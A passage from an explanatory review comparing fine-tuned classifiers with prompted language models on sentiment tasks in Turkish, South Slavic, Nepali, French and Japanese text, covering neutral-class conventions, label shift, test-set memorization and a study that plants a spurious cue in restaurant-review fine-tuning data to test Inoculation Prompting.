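| Logistic regression | 79.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 77.3 | 31.2 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 70.8 | 16.0 | 86.8 |

Even logistic regression beat the prompted models. GPT-OSS 20B came close with 79.0% accuracy, but that figure leaves out 148 reviews that the model did not label. Counting them as errors lowers its accuracy to 69.9%.

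Almost all of Qwen's disadvantage comes from neutral reviews. Most of the language models tended to put these in one of the other classes, and Llama labelled 70% of them positive. On positive and negative reviews, Qwen was as accurate as BERTurk. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that tests without a neutral class can make language models look better than they are.

Judging by their figures, BERTurk could do better still on a task with only two classes. It classified 90.4% of the positive and negative reviews correctly, and when it labelled one of them positive or negative, it was right 99.3% of the time. It therefore labelled about 9% of them neutral and gave fewer than 1% the opposite label. If it had been forced to choose between positive and negative, it would presumably have got many of that 9% right.

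The neutral class also depends on a labeling convention that the prompted models were not given. One review labeled neutral advises buyers to order a larger size because the item is tight, and calls the quality average. Another reader could reasonably call that a complaint. BERTurk could learn how these two annotators decided from about 1,150 neutral training reviews.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about other models. Karakaş and Şimşek removed common words, numbers and special characters from all reviews, including the test reviews. BERTurk was trained on text in that form, but the prompted models were given it without such training, and words such as "but" can matter in a mixed review. The prompted models also had only 8 to 32 billion parameters, and far stronger models already existed when the study appeared.

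### Parliamentary speeches and Nepali tweets

Stronger models have done better against fine-tuned classifiers. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with a classifier fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled sentences from parliaments. The prompted models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and several open-weight models, and none received any examples. On sentences from parliamentary debates in Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and English, most of them matched or beat the fine-tuned classifier at labelling sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were consistently worse.

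Fine-tuned models remained much faster than large language models. On a related task, sorting speeches by topic, the fine-tuned classifier needed 0.02 seconds per text, most language models between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 5.5 seconds. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe most of the language models as three to seven times slower, but their times imply a factor of 30 to 70. At these speeds, classifying ten million reviews one at a time would take about two days with the fine-tuned classifier and several months with most of the language models.

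The results for late-2026 models are on Nepali text. In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two people label sentences from tweets by politicians and journalists, then compared fine-tuned Nepali and multilingual transformers with language models given no examples. The table shows macro-F1 on 479 test sentences. On the five-point scale, a predicted label counts as correct if it matches either annotator's label.

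| Model | Three classes | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word and character features | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| IndicBERTv2, fine-tuned | 86.7 | 73.4 |
| NepBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.6 | 83.8 |

With three classes, the differences between the best fine-tuned and prompted models could be due to chance. On the five-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5 is at least 10 points ahead of every fine-tuned model. Baral and colleagues attribute this gap to a shortage of extreme examples, since only 14 of the 2,235 training sentences are unanimously "strongly negative". A prompted model doesn't need many examples of a class to predict it.

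The fine-tuned scores depend heavily on a tokenizer setting. By default, NepBERTa's tokenizer deletes many Nepali vowel signs. Correcting this raised NepBERTa's three-class score from 79.3 to 87.7. Without the correction, Claude would have appeared to beat NepBERTa by 10 points instead of 2.

Nepali tweets are also difficult for people. The two annotators chose the same point on the five-point scale for 49.5% of the sentences (kappa 0.289), which researchers usually describe as fair agreement. With three classes, they agreed on 65.5% (kappa 0.465). They gave opposite labels to only 2.4% of sentences, so nearly all their disagreements were about how strong the sentiment was or whether a sentence was neutral. One annotator chose neutral for 47% of the sentences that the other called positive.

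A classifier that copied the first annotator perfectly would agree with the second only 65.5% of the time. A low score on neutral texts can therefore mean that a model follows a different but defensible convention. Baral and colleagues removed the 1,704 sentences whose class the annotators disagreed on, which excluded most of the difficult cases at the boundary of the neutral class. The Nepali results show that current models can read sentiment in a low-resource language, but not whether the same models would draw the neutral boundary correctly in Turkish.

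### What current models still get wrong

Newer language models may not share the weaknesses of older ones. Kumar and Mishra (2025) report in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, that language models perform significantly worse on text unlike their training data, but they cite a 2022 source for this. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 22 had largely disappeared in newer models and another 17 had weakened. Failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, had mostly gone, and the findings that persisted mostly concerned preferences and judgement.

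Large language models still make a few errors on product reviews, and these are unevenly split between positive and negative reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, half of them positive. The test excluded three-star reviews, and the models were given no examples. Accuracy was between 95.4% and 96.8% in both languages. In French, each model mislabelled only 2 of the 250 negative reviews but between 14 and 21 of the positive ones. Most of the mislabelled positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème", because the customer was satisfied overall but mentioned a fault.

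Label shift still affects pretrained and large language models. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91.6% of positive French reviews and 99.2% of negative ones. If these rates hold elsewhere, its accuracy would be 93.1% in a shop where 80% of reviews are positive and 97.7% in one where 20% are. In the first shop, it would label 73% of reviews positive. The correction that Lipton and colleagues proposed for ordinary classifiers would also work, as long as the shop has enough labelled reviews to measure the two rates.

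Conventions that a label's name doesn't express are a more general problem. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the classifiers from 24 published studies with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a question. None of the 46 test sets concerns the sentiment of reviews. Jev, which was given no training labels, matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the study's own labels. Jev did worse on the other 34 sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of those results mainly to an unstated annotation convention. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a similar model from OpenAI, showed the same overall pattern.

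Writing the conventions into the question raised Jev's score by only 2.5 points on average. Labelled examples helped much more. With 500 for training and some for validation, optimising the questions closed a median 72% of the gap to the published methods, and fine-tuning the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. A shop with its own definition of a neutral review will probably gain more from a few hundred labelled reviews than from careful wording of the prompt.

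These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't test a change of domain. The researchers tested each of the fine-tuned Turkish, Nepali and parliamentary classifiers on the same kind of text it was trained on, which is where fine-tuned models are strongest. BERTurk's 6-point lead over Qwen might disappear on Turkish hotel reviews. A direct test would repeat Calderon and colleagues' experiment with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and all three classes.

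### When the model may have read the test reviews

In the older experiments, researchers knew which domains a classifier had been trained on because they had chosen its training reviews. They can't know this for a language model whose developer keeps the pretraining data secret. Reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb have been public for years, both on the sites and in research datasets. A model tested on kitchen products as an "unseen domain" may therefore have been trained on thousands of kitchen reviews, or even on the test set itself.

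It matters what exactly the model has read. Experience with other kitchen reviews is a real advantage that the model will still have when new ones arrive. Having read a test review together with its star rating is different, because the model can then recall the answer, and this will not help with tomorrow's reviews. If a model remembers the labels of a share c of the test reviews and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its measured accuracy is

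c + (1 − c)a.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 94.7 across domains, and DeBERTa had 91.7. If one treats F1 as accuracy and assumes that GPT-4 would otherwise have done no better than DeBERTa, GPT-4 would need to have memorized roughly 36% of the labels to reach its score, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.917 = 0.947. That much memorization seems unlikely but not impossible for Amazon reviews that researchers have shared since 2007. Under the same assumptions, memorizing 12% of the labels would be enough for a one-point lead over DeBERTa.

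The South Slavic study shows how difficult the question is to settle. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues withheld their topic and genre test sets from the public so that developers could not train on them, but the sentiment test sets were already public. Relative to the fine-tuned classifier, prompted models did best on sentiment. This result is consistent with the models having seen the answers in training, but also with the researchers' own explanation that sentiment is a more familiar concept than the detailed topic and genre categories.

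New labels partly protect a test against memorization. The Nepali tweets date from December 2017 to August 2026, so a model could have read many of them, but it could not have seen the annotators' new labels. The French and Japanese reviews come from a public dataset that includes the star ratings, so memorization could have raised those scores slightly. The safest test uses unpublished labels on either private comments or reviews written after the model's training ended. Even then, the model may have seen other text from the same domain, and a test on newer reviews also measures the effect of time.

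### A planted cue in restaurant reviews

Developers who have labelled reviews can fine-tune a large language model instead of prompting it, but this can make the model rely on spurious cues again. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the subjects it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. They selected the training data so that every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relationship in the test data, so a model that had learned to rely on the ambiance tag would do badly. Ordinary fine-tuning gave much lower accuracy than training on data without the planted cue.

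Their remedy is to describe the cue in the training prompt. They added an instruction such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to each training example and left it out of the test prompts. The model trained this way was much more accurate than both the original model and the one fine-tuned without the instruction. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. When a model had been fine-tuned without the instruction, telling it at test time that scores do not depend on the category made only a small difference.

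A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so training does less to build it into the weights. In standard training, the push towards the correct label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a review tagged "ambiance" has a score of 4, and the model gives that score a probability of 0.4 without the instruction and 0.8 with it (invented numbers). The push is then a third as strong with the instruction as without it. The model still has to learn how the text expresses an opinion, because the instruction doesn't specify which tagged reviews deserve a 3 and which a 4.

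Further tests support this account. Instructions that named the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use is not enough. The more strongly an instruction made the original model favour reviews that mention ambiance, the better it worked in training (correlation 0.90). Wichers and colleagues also planted a less obvious cue, based on food and without added tags, and the method again beat the alternatives.

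The planted cue was much stronger than most real ones because it separated high from low scores without exception. The experiment therefore shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn a spurious cue from reviews, but not how often this happens with ordinary data or larger models. The method also requires developers to know the cue before training. For reviews, they might take candidates from a list of suspicious words like the one Wang and Culotta's method produces. A wrong candidate should do little harm, because Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they described a cue that the training data did not contain.
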